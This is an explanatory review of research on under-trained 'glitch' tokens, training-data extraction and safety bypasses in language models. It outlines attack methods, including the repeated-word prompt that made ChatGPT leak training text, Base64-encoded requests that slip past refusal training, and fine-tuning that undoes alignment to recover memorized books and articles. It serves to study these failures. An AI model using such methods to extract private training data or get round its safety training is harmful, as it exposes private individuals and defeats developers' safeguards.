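# Rarely seen inputs, memorized training data and unsafe behavior in language models

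## What is being asked, and what would answer it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, and their developers then train them to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. These models can fail in two seemingly unrelated ways. A model may repeat passages of its training text word for word, including private details and copyrighted work, or it may carry out a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Researchers have provoked both failures with unusual inputs, such as one word repeated hundreds of times or a request written in an encoding that safety training never used. This suggests that both failures may occur because the training data did not prepare the model for such inputs. If so, one fix might prevent both.

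The question goes back to February 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 models could not repeat certain odd vocabulary entries, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", and produced evasions, insults or unrelated words instead. In July, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed some failures of safety training to inputs that a model's initial, broad training covers but its safety training does not. They called this mismatched generalization. In November, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, and after a while it stopped repeating the word and emitted passages of its training data.

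### From text to chat model

A language model takes numbers as input, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says this vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and merges neighboring pairs, in an order of priority learned from a sample of text, until no merge rule applies. The result is always the same for a given text, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) calls it the canonical tokenization. Other token sequences can spell the same characters, and a model that receives one of them gets a different input even though a human reader would see no change.

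Each token number points to an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training adjusts these lists, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset, so a string that is common there may get its own token but be almost absent from the model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens. In models with separate input and output embeddings, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in training stays near its starting value or shrinks toward zero.

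"Glitch token" is the popular name for an under-trained token that makes a model misbehave, though usage varies. Tang and colleagues count any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or give the length of in characters, which includes 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo, who tested a range of other models, typically confirmed 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Many tokens that fail Tang and colleagues' broader test have probably had plenty of training.

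In pretraining, a model goes through trillions of tokens, predicting each one from those before it, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely. The result is a base model, which treats even an instruction as text to continue. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example dialogues, followed by methods that favor the answers people or other models prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse certain categories of request. An input counts as a safety bypass when the model gives an on-topic response to a request it should have refused. Wei and colleagues classify confused or off-topic replies separately.

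*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that all of post-training relies on a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where each message begins and ends and whose turn it is. A chat model therefore differs from its base model in how users can prompt it, as well as in its learned behavior. A base model given half a paragraph will continue it, but a chat model receives the same text inside the user's message and starts its reply only after the marker for the assistant's turn, so plain continuation is harder to get.

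*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model's weights store a piece of training data, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that piece in its output. A model may store text that nobody manages to extract, so extraction may not reveal everything the model has kept. The usual standard for extraction is a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this number after comparing a large training collection with news articles published after it was assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

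### Two kinds of coverage

"Poor training coverage" can mean two things, because a chat model trains on both pretraining data and safety-training data. Pretraining coverage is how much the pretraining data resembled a given input, and safety coverage is how much the safety-training data did. The pretraining data are far larger and more varied, so an input can have high pretraining coverage but low safety coverage.

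| | High safety coverage | Low safety coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **High pretraining coverage** | An ordinary question in plain English | A request written in Base64 |
| **Low pretraining coverage** | A chat-template marker | An under-trained token |

Base64 is a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues argue that large models learn it in pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. If so, the model can read a request in Base64 but has not learned to refuse it in that form. With an under-trained token, the model has learned little about how to process the token itself, so confusion is the more natural expectation. Such a token could produce a bypass only if the rest of the message were clear enough for the model to understand the request.

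Chat-template markers are an unusual case. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training in which the final template is introduced only during supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the roles in a conversation and their control tokens. From then on, every example of refusal appears between these markers. The markers also show that low pretraining coverage isn't enough on its own to cause a failure, since every conversation with a chat model contains them and would otherwise be at risk. Later training can evidently make up for what pretraining left out.

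Real inputs fit the table less neatly. Land and Bartolo found signs of training in some special tokens they expected to be wholly untrained, probably because code repositories and guides to language models mention those tokens in ordinary text. A token can also appear often in training without the model learning from it. For one model in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about 5% of the training tokens were padding, a filler that evens out sequence lengths. The developers excluded padding from the prediction task, so those appearances did not train its embedding. Because a raw count can mislead in this way, coverage has to mean exposure from which the model learns.

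Both kinds of coverage describe the input, and how rare the recited passage was in the training data is a separate question. Models are most likely to memorize text that the data repeat often. Nasr and colleagues compared passages with different numbers of copies in a public training set and found the heavily duplicated ones easier to extract. A rare input can thus bring out very common text, such as a software license or a copyright header. The measurements probably exaggerate the effect of duplication somewhat, because the same team identified training data in ChatGPT's output by matching it against nine terabytes of web text, where a passage with many copies is more likely to appear at least once. When they searched the web by hand for 494 samples of output, they found 150 of them, while their own collection contained 70.

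### Three hypotheses and their predictions

According to the coverage hypothesis, poor coverage of an input itself causes both failures. It predicts that recitation and bypasses become more frequent the further an input lies from the training data, and that familiar inputs seldom trigger either. A repair aimed at one failure should then also help with the other, provided it addresses poor coverage, for instance by training the model on the neglected kind of input or by rewriting the input into tokens that were common in its training data. A filter that catches memorized passages in the output does not change coverage, so its failure to stop bypasses would not count against the hypothesis.

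Coverage depends on the input and the data, so two models with the same data should break on the same inputs. For bypasses, this can be tested fairly directly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used one-billion-parameter base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three runs per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They then tried 3,212 bypass attempts on each of the 150 resulting models and compared, prompt by prompt, how often each model failed to refuse. Two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984. Two from separate runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779.

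Which inputs break a model therefore depends in good part on something other than the content of the data. A weaker form of the coverage hypothesis is still possible. The correlation of 0.779 between models with different pretraining data is still high, and all of those models shared their safety data, so common gaps in safety coverage could account for some of the agreement. The dataset also explained 49% of the variance in how often models broke, which is a separate question from which prompts broke them. And swapping one large dataset for another may barely change how well any particular prompt is covered.

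According to the hidden-behavior hypothesis, post-training conceals memorized text and unsafe abilities without removing them, so anything that weakens the effect of post-training can bring out both. Strange inputs can do this, but unlike the coverage hypothesis, this one implies that familiar text should work too. A plainly worded instruction or some further training on ordinary prose could be enough. A repair aimed at one failure would block one way of bringing out the hidden material but leave the material in place. Blocking a class of odd inputs would stop only the recitation and safety bypasses that those inputs cause, and deleting memorized passages from the weights would not improve refusal.

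There is strong evidence that post-trained models can retain memorized text that they rarely recite. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model the beginning of each and looked for the final 50 tokens. ChatGPT produced them in 3.5% of cases. A sister model without the conversational format, closer to a base model but also post-trained, produced them in 75%. The text had survived post-training, but it is less clear why ChatGPT recited it so rarely, since the chat format alone makes continuation awkward, whether or not the model has learned to withhold anything.

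Fine-tuning avoids that doubt and needs no strange input. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands of training examples with two methods that undo a model's alignment. Cooper, a co-author, recounts that one method was to fine-tune ChatGPT through its public interface, after which the model reproduced pieces of newspaper articles from its earlier training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports the same effect on a much larger scale for whole books, with up to 85–90% of a book's words recovered. Cooper rejects those percentages, and the objection is serious. The measure counts matches as short as five words, the prompts contain detailed plot summaries that may reveal the wording, and the study lacks control experiments to show how many matches arise without memorization. Cooper does accept the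 study's longest verbatim runs, of hundreds of words, as genuine extraction, and those are enough for the hidden-behavior hypothesis.

Support for the general picture of post-training is more mixed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on questions such as whether a person or an AI had written a text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers did not. On average, post-training made the answers about authorship worse, but it corrected several base models' wrong answers on another task, judging negated statements. Post-training therefore mainly changed how a model turns what it represents into an answer, which fits the idea that it hides things without removing them. But in the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the change was largely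 in the early layers, so it was not just a shallow adjustment to the final ones. Laubrock studied judgments about texts, and refusals or memorized text may behave differently.

The two failures may also have little to do with each other. Under the separate-causes hypothesis, each has its own mechanism, and strange inputs happen to trigger both. The inputs that cause the most recitation need not cause the most bypasses. Familiar triggers should differ too. The opening of a famous text might lead the model to recite the rest without weakening any refusal, while a cleverly framed request might bypass a refusal without drawing out memorized text. Fixing one failure would leave the other unchanged.

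Some details suggest that training-data leaks and safety bypasses work differently. The repeated-word leak worked only with words that form a single token, and safety bypasses have no obvious equivalent condition. Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives as a second source of bypasses, besides mismatched generalization. In these cases, a plain-English input brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, and the model follows the instructions. This has little to do with how well training covered the input or with memorized text. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless see leaks and bypasses as related, and present their leak as another case of adversarial prompts undoing alignment.

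Strange inputs alone cannot distinguish the three hypotheses, because all three allow a model to recite training data and behave unsafely on such inputs. Familiar inputs can separate the coverage hypothesis from the hidden-behavior hypothesis, provided the experimenter checks that both pretraining and safety training covered them well. Testing for separate causes requires counting both failures in the same model on the same inputs. Even if the failures closely matched, the input might have triggered two mechanisms at once. *GlitchPatch* replaces a glitch token with tokens that spell the same characters and that the model handles better. It does not change the model, and on average it repairs 85% of glitch tokens across ten models. Tang and colleagues scored the repair on repeating, spelling and counting characters. The most informative experiment would make the same swap in inputs that had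 caused both failures, and score recitation and refusal before and after, to test whether the coverage of those tokens caused the failures.

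## Finding under-trained tokens and recording what they do

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe how they found glitch tokens by accident while developing a way to search for inputs that make a language model produce a chosen output. To understand the space they were searching, they grouped a model's token embeddings into clusters, most of which held words with related meanings. But when they looked up the token nearest to the center of each cluster, the same few strings kept appearing whatever the cluster was about, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and GPT-3, they found that many of these tokens lay closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the shortest embedding vectors.

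Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings and found that it could not repeat them. To count such tokens, they had an instruction-following version of GPT-3 repeat every token in the vocabulary, and discarded the ones it got right. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often fragments of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". Such fragments seldom stand alone in text, but the model had evidently learned which words they belong to. A model can therefore fail to repeat a token for reasons other than a lack of training, which complicates every later count.

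### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model never learned

Many of the strings seemed to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included such pages, while OpenAI had selected the models' training text more carefully. Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, which could be enough for a tokenizer to give their usernames their own tokens. A later filter against comments without real text would have removed almost all of these comments from the training data. This is guesswork about OpenAI's data, and another reader found a second possible source for the usernames, a GitHub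 repository with the code for the forum's leaderboard.

The models may have seen some of these names a few times. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182", and one reader found that it sometimes treated the forum's usernames as numbers, which would make sense if the names mostly appeared next to numbers. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* gives more direct evidence on frequency by counting how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, contained each token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens, and most of the rare tokens tested caused abnormal behavior, although some known glitch tokens were not rare.

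A model uses an input embedding to read a token and an output embedding to predict it. The input embedding is used only where the token occurs, so if the token never occurs in the training text, only weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters, changes that embedding.

The model uses every token's output embedding at every position, because it scores the whole vocabulary as possible next tokens. The score for a token *v* is the dot product of its output embedding *u* with the model's internal state *h*, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. If *v* gets probability *p*, the gradient of the prediction error with respect to *u* is (*p* − 1)*h* when *v* is the correct token and *p h* when it is not. Training moves *u* against this gradient. A token that never occurs in the training data is never correct, so every step pushes its output embedding away from the current *h*,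 and the output embeddings of all unused tokens drift in roughly the same direction.

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table of vectors for input and output. In these models, training on the output side also changes the input vectors, so an unused token's vector may not stay where it started. This may be why the tokens' location varies so much. A follow-up by Rumbelow and Watkins, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), found the anomalous tokens close to the average embedding in the smallest GPT-2 model and in GPT-J, which has separate tables, but as far from it as possible in the largest GPT-2 model. Under-trained tokens therefore can't be found by looking in the same part of the embedding space in every model.

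### Searching the weights and checking the candidates

Land and Bartolo built their detection method around this difference. They begin by sorting the vocabulary and setting aside entries that ordinary text can't produce or that a prompt can't test, such as incomplete pieces of a character. They then calculate an indicator for each token from the model's weights alone:

- If the model has separate input and output embeddings, the indicator is the length of the token's input embedding. A short vector suggests that training rarely touched it.
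- If the model shares one table, they start from tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders the developers added to fill out the vocabulary. They average the output embeddings of these tokens and measure how far each other token points away from that average, using cosine distance. A small distance is suspicious.

They take the most suspicious 2% of tokens as candidates and test each one by prompting the model to repeat it, in formats where a normal token would be a very likely answer. They confirm a candidate only if the model gives it a probability below 1%. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, they confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates. The confirmed tokens make up about 0.4% of the vocabulary. The other 1,984 candidates passed the test, so unusual weights alone don't show that a token causes trouble.

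The indicators seem to measure how often each token appeared in training. Land and Bartolo tested this on OLMo, whose training data is public, by comparing the indicators with each token's frequency in that data. The rarest tokens had the values that most strongly suggested under-training. The method's main limits are that it requires access to the weights and leaves 98% of the vocabulary unchecked in most models. The number of confirmed tokens is therefore a lower bound on the number of under-trained tokens.

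### How the definition drives the count

A behavioral test checks only whether the model handles a token correctly, without examining the weights. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested seven chat models on repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, a test that Tang and colleagues later adopted. They found 7,895 glitch tokens in three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total. Because testing a whole vocabulary typically took over a week, they also built GlitchHunter, which uses their observation that glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. It groups neighboring tokens into clusters, tests each cluster for failures and continues the search within clusters that contain some.

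In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard, counting a token only if the model failed the repetition task in three different wordings. Their tool looks for tokens after which the model is very unsure what to output, as measured by the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Each method proposed 2,000 tokens per model. Across ten models, an average of 980 of GlitchMiner's proposals met the standard, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's indicators and 93 for GlitchHunter. Li and colleagues had reported a precision of up to 99% for GlitchHunter, but they used a looser standard, which may account for part of the gap.

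Tang and colleagues applied the three-task test to ten newer models and counted the failures again under narrower definitions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models, which share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the published counts differ by a factor of 40.

| What counts | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious weights, and a probability below 1% when repeating (Land and Bartolo) | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% |
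| Fails to repeat in three wordings, among 2,000 tokens proposed by GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,164 | 0.9% |
| Fails to repeat (Tang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell (Tang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count characters (Tang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Part of this difference comes from searches that stopped early. When Wu and colleagues ran Land and Bartolo's indicators on Llama 3.1 8B, 664 of the first thousand candidates failed the repetition test but only 271 of the second thousand did, as expected if tokens with abnormal weights are a limited group. GlitchMiner found 568 failures in its first thousand and 596 in its second, so its count had not started to fall. Evidently, many tokens with fairly normal-looking weights also fail the test.

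The broad count certainly includes tokens that had plenty of training. Li and colleagues' list includes the ordinary English word "hierarchy" because GPT-3.5 misspelled it. They also counted it as a failure when GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, although the likely cause is safety training that worked as intended. Their glitch tokens made up between 2% and 3.4% of all tokens, on average, in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, so they can't all be nearly absent from text of this kind.

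Failures also depend on model size. Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 failures in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 15,878 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 2 and found that only about a third of the glitch tokens were common to both. The models in each pair share a tokenizer and were presumably trained on much the same data, so training-data coverage alone can't explain why one fails where the other succeeds. Chang and colleagues' bypass experiment supports this, since models with the same pretraining data still failed on partly different prompts.

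Tang and colleagues defend the length task by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so the failures can't just reflect a general weakness at counting. That is a fair point, but a particular token can still be hard to count because, for instance, it is long or in an unusual script. About a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's failures were on the length task alone. The longer list is useful to a developer who wants a reliable product, but it is weak evidence for the coverage hypothesis, because getting unsafe answers by inserting these tokens into requests doesn't show that poor coverage was the cause.

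Newer models still have the problem, at least by behavioral tests. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, failed at least one of the three tasks on 11.9% of its vocabulary and the repetition task on 6.8%. The evidence for leading closed models is more anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report about GPT-6 and a forum post about Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report describes an endless repetition loop, which could be caused by an under-trained token or by another fault.

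### Strange tokens and strange text

In their follow-up, Rumbelow and Watkins ran a comparison that helps to rule out the possibility that models are confused by the strange strings that glitch tokens usually spell, rather than by the tokens themselves. They gave three models a few examples of repetition and then a new item to repeat, which was one of 85 anomalous tokens, 100 English words or 100 random mixtures of letters and digits.

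| Model | Anomalous tokens | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 (largest) | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The random strings were surely as rare in the training data as any username, yet the models repeated them about as well as ordinary words. A tokenizer breaks such a string into short pieces that appear many times in the training data in other contexts. In an example from Li and colleagues, a version of GPT-3 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome when its tokenizer split the name in two. Without the space before the name, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model's answer was about curry dishes.

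Coverage, in the sense of the coverage hypothesis, therefore depends on the tokens a model receives, and text that looks bizarre to a human reader can consist entirely of well-trained tokens. However, the models in these tests only had to copy text. An unusual string of well-trained tokens might still be very different from anything in the safety training.

### What the models produce instead

Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the responses by hand. Some were evasions, such as a claim not to have heard the question. Others were wrong words, which sometimes began like the token and sometimes had no visible connection to it. For example, ChatGPT reliably repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". In other responses, the model spelled out a different word letter by letter, named another glitch token, insulted the user or made ominous jokes. The instruction-following GPT-3 model gave the strangest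 answers, while the base models GPT-2 and GPT-J mostly gave blander ones.

Li and colleagues used five categories and measured how common each was. The table gives the shares of failed repetitions for four of their seven models.

| Response | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss with a spelling mistake | 13% | 2% | 27% | 11% |
| Unrelated or wrongly related word | 10% | 1% | 16% | 14% |
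| Restates the request or asks for clarification | 24% | 24% | 27% | 28% |
| Random characters | 53% | 72% | 30% | 47% |
| Says it can't comply | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Random characters are so common partly because many of the tokens are strings of punctuation, and the model answers with different punctuation. Insults are too rare to have their own category, though Li and colleagues reproduced one. An insult in reply to a harmless request is a failure of the chat model, but it isn't a safety bypass as defined here, because the user didn't ask for anything that safety training teaches the model to refuse.

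The responses were also unstable. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. But GPT-3 often gave different answers when a prompt contained a glitch token. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that several continuations were almost equally probable, so rounding errors determined which one was chosen. Wu and colleagues found higher average entropy for glitch tokens than for normal ones in all ten models, which fits this explanation. The explanation doesn't fit every token, though, because a model that answers "distribute" every time appears to strongly favor one wrong answer.

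Hardly any of these responses look like recited training text. The best candidate is the opening of the Ten Commandments, which the largest GPT-2 model produced when asked to repeat an anomalous token. The 40-word passage matches the English Standard Version of the Bible. It is about 45 tokens long if each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, just short of the usual standard for extraction. The instruction-following GPT-3 model also produced a version of the American emergency broadcast announcement, but that was shorter and followed the standard wording only loosely.

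Even the biblical passage is weak evidence that under-trained tokens cause recitation. It is among the most frequently copied texts in English, and the same model gave several other grand declarations that began with "I am". The token may have only led the model to write those two words, and the model may then have continued a famous text as it ordinarily would. GPT-2 is also a base model, so it had no post-training for the token to disrupt.

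The scarcity of recited text isn't strong evidence against a link either, because these tests were poorly suited to finding such text. Land and Bartolo measured the probability of the repeated token, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the model predicted it. Tang and colleagues stopped each response after 64 tokens, barely enough for a 50-token match. When Li and colleagues let the models write freely, responses to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, against 59 for normal tokens. Those responses were long enough to contain recitation, but Li and colleagues sorted them by their visible form. A proper test would collect long responses to confirmed under-trained tokens and to matched normal tokens, then search a known training set for both.

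### What a token's string reveals about the training data

Glitch tokens leak some information about training data without the model having to recite it. Anyone who can read the vocabulary can see which odd strings were common in the tokenizer's data. Land and Bartolo traced under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to single documents. But these strings show only what data the tokenizer's developers used, not what the model was trained on.

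Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, tried to find out which of these strings appeared in the models' training data. GPT-oss is a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, and it uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5. Finke measured the length of every token's input embedding vector in GPT-oss. One group of tokens had very short vectors, as expected for untrained tokens. The tokens with the longest vectors included common English words and terms used in code, but also many odd strings in other languages, such as Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

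Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked five models, three from the GPT-5 family and the two GPT-oss models, to translate each one and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. All five got a few tokens right every time, and none recognized certain others. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate. Since a model receives a token as a number and can't read its characters directly, a correct translation suggests that the token appeared in its training data. Inferring whether a particular piece of text was in a model's training data is called membership inference.

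The recognized tokens also tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between the number of results and the number of correct answers. GitHub is a plausible source because it holds spam pages and blocklists that contain such phrases, but Finke notes that a phrase with many results there may be more common everywhere. A reader objected that the length of an embedding reflects many factors besides exposure to data. That weakens conclusions based on the lengths alone, but Finke used them mainly to choose which tokens to test, and the translations are separate evidence.

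One of Finke's examples also shows that failure to repeat a token is a poor measure of what a model has learned about it. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people", which is close in meaning but in the wrong language. If this was more than chance, the token had received enough training to acquire a rough meaning, but too little for the model to reproduce it. The inference about the training data is also limited, since it can suggest that a phrase of a few characters was present but recovers none of the surrounding text.

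## Measuring memorized text with ordinary prompts

The tests of under-trained tokens produced hardly any training text. Judging that result requires knowing how much training text models reproduce when the prompt is familiar. Researchers have measured this since 2020, mostly by prompting models with snippets of web text or the openings of passages from their training data.

### Three measures of extraction

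Discoverable extraction starts from a passage in the training data. The researcher splits it into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix and checks whether it produces the suffix exactly. The model typically uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. Because the prompt is copied from the pretraining data, this test measures recitation when pretraining coverage of the prompt is as good as possible.

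Nasr and colleagues define extractable memorization as training text that someone without access to the training data can make the model produce. This is closer to a real attack but harder to measure, because the researcher doesn't know which passage to expect and has to search the training data for whatever the model produces.

Both measures produce yes-or-no results, but chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt can vary. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate the probability *p* that the model produces the whole suffix in one attempt. To get *p*, they multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the text before it, which can all be computed in a single pass through the model. The product shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens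 has a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In one example, Pythia 12B, an open base model, had a 16.2% chance of completing a training passage. The probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.838⁶, or about 65%, in six attempts and 95% in 17. Greedy decoding would never produce this passage. It gets the first 36 tokens of the suffix right, but the correct next token is only the model's second most likely, so the output diverges from the passage there.

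Such near misses are common. Greedy decoding with the smaller Pythia 2.8B recovered 1.3% of 10,000 passages from Enron emails in the training data, while random sampling would recover about 9% with unlimited attempts. However, the greedy figure can overstate how much a user would recover in only a few tries.

### What counts as a match

The 50-token rule guards against coincidence. Nasr and colleagues also require the matching text to be reasonably varied, which excludes runs of blank space and lists of numbers. To find matches, they use a suffix array, an index of every position in a body of text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other and lets a program find them by repeatedly halving the search range. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. They checked ChatGPT's output against nine terabytes of web text.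 The index for that text took up 45 terabytes, and the whole evaluation took three weeks on a 176-core machine.

A match shows that the passage was in the searched text, but not that the model had memorized it, because a good model can also predict some text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a valid claim of extraction needs a control, which means running the same procedure on comparable text from outside the training data. In their simplest example, a chatbot asked to repeat a passage of training text does so almost perfectly, but it does just as well with new text, so its success is no evidence of memorization.

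They applied the control to OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training data ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the continuation.

| Length of continuation | Training text completed | Estimated rate for unseen text |
|---|---|---|
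| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions would therefore have occurred without memorization. At 50 tokens, the model completed only one control passage, which turned out not to be new text. This supports the 50-token rule and casts doubt on studies that count much shorter matches.

Researchers can also use the control to set the threshold for probabilistic extraction. They calculate *p* for the unseen passages and count a training passage as memorized only if its *p* is higher than nearly all of theirs. With a threshold that only 0.1% of unseen text would pass, the estimated share of memorized passages was 2.6% for 50-token continuations and 1.1% for 10-token ones. Longer continuations are harder to produce but give better evidence of memorization. The method depends on finding unseen text of the same kind, which is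 difficult when new writing quotes old writing.

### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2023

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that extraction works on a large model trained on ordinary web pages. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and picked 1,800 that looked memorized, mainly by looking for text that GPT-2 predicted much better than another model did, or much better than the text's compressed size would suggest. Web searches and a check by OpenAI against the training data confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples. Most were news, log files, licenses and similar material, but some contained private individuals' contact details.

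The samples came from three methods, with 200,000 from each. Samples that continued 5 to 10 tokens of ordinary web text yielded 273 memorized examples, and samples that started from nothing yielded 191. In the remaining samples, the first 20 or so tokens were far more random than usual, which made the openings improbable. These samples yielded only 140. The coverage hypothesis would predict the opposite order. Web text did better than the empty start because it led to more varied output, but the random openings were meant to increase variety too.

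Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, then measured what makes discoverable extraction more likely, using the GPT-Neo family of open base models. Three factors mattered:

- **Model size.** A model ten times larger completed an additional 19 percentage points of the test passages.
- **Duplication.** The rate rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data, from passages that appeared twice to passages that appeared 900 times. Some passages with only a few copies were extractable too.
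- **Prompt length.** The largest model, GPT-J, completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of the original text and 65% after 450.

The test set deliberately contained far more duplicated text than the training data, so these percentages are useful only for comparison. In a random sample, GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training data. As an early version of the control, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

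Recitation roughly doubled when the prompt contained a longer excerpt from the training data, which gives the model more familiar text to continue from.

The experiments above used prompts from the training data. Nasr and colleagues instead measured what an outsider could get. They prompted models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the output for matches of at least 50 tokens. The table gives the share of all generated tokens that belonged to these matches.

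| Model | Memorized share of output |
|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | 1.44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.85% |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.79% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.55% |
| GPT-J | 0.22% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.12% |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.03% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.02% |

For the models with secret training data, the figures are lower bounds, because the nine terabytes of web text surely does not contain all of that data. Even low rates can add up to a lot of memorized text. One billion tokens of output from RedPajama 7B contained 2.9 million different memorized sequences.

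In the discoverable extraction test, GPT-J completed about 5,000 passages when given the true prefix. When prompted with random snippets, it also produced 36% of these passages somewhere in several hundred billion tokens of output. That output contained another 618 passages that the model had failed to produce from the true prefix. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused those failures, because it can miss a passage when a single token is the model's second choice.

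ChatGPT's rate of reciting memorized text is the baseline for the repeated-word leak. A related model recited about 40 times as much, but the tests differed slightly because ChatGPT received its snippets inside a user's message, with a request to repeat and continue them. In one published example, it repeated the snippet and then greeted the user. The chat format may therefore explain part of ChatGPT's low rate.

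### Whole books

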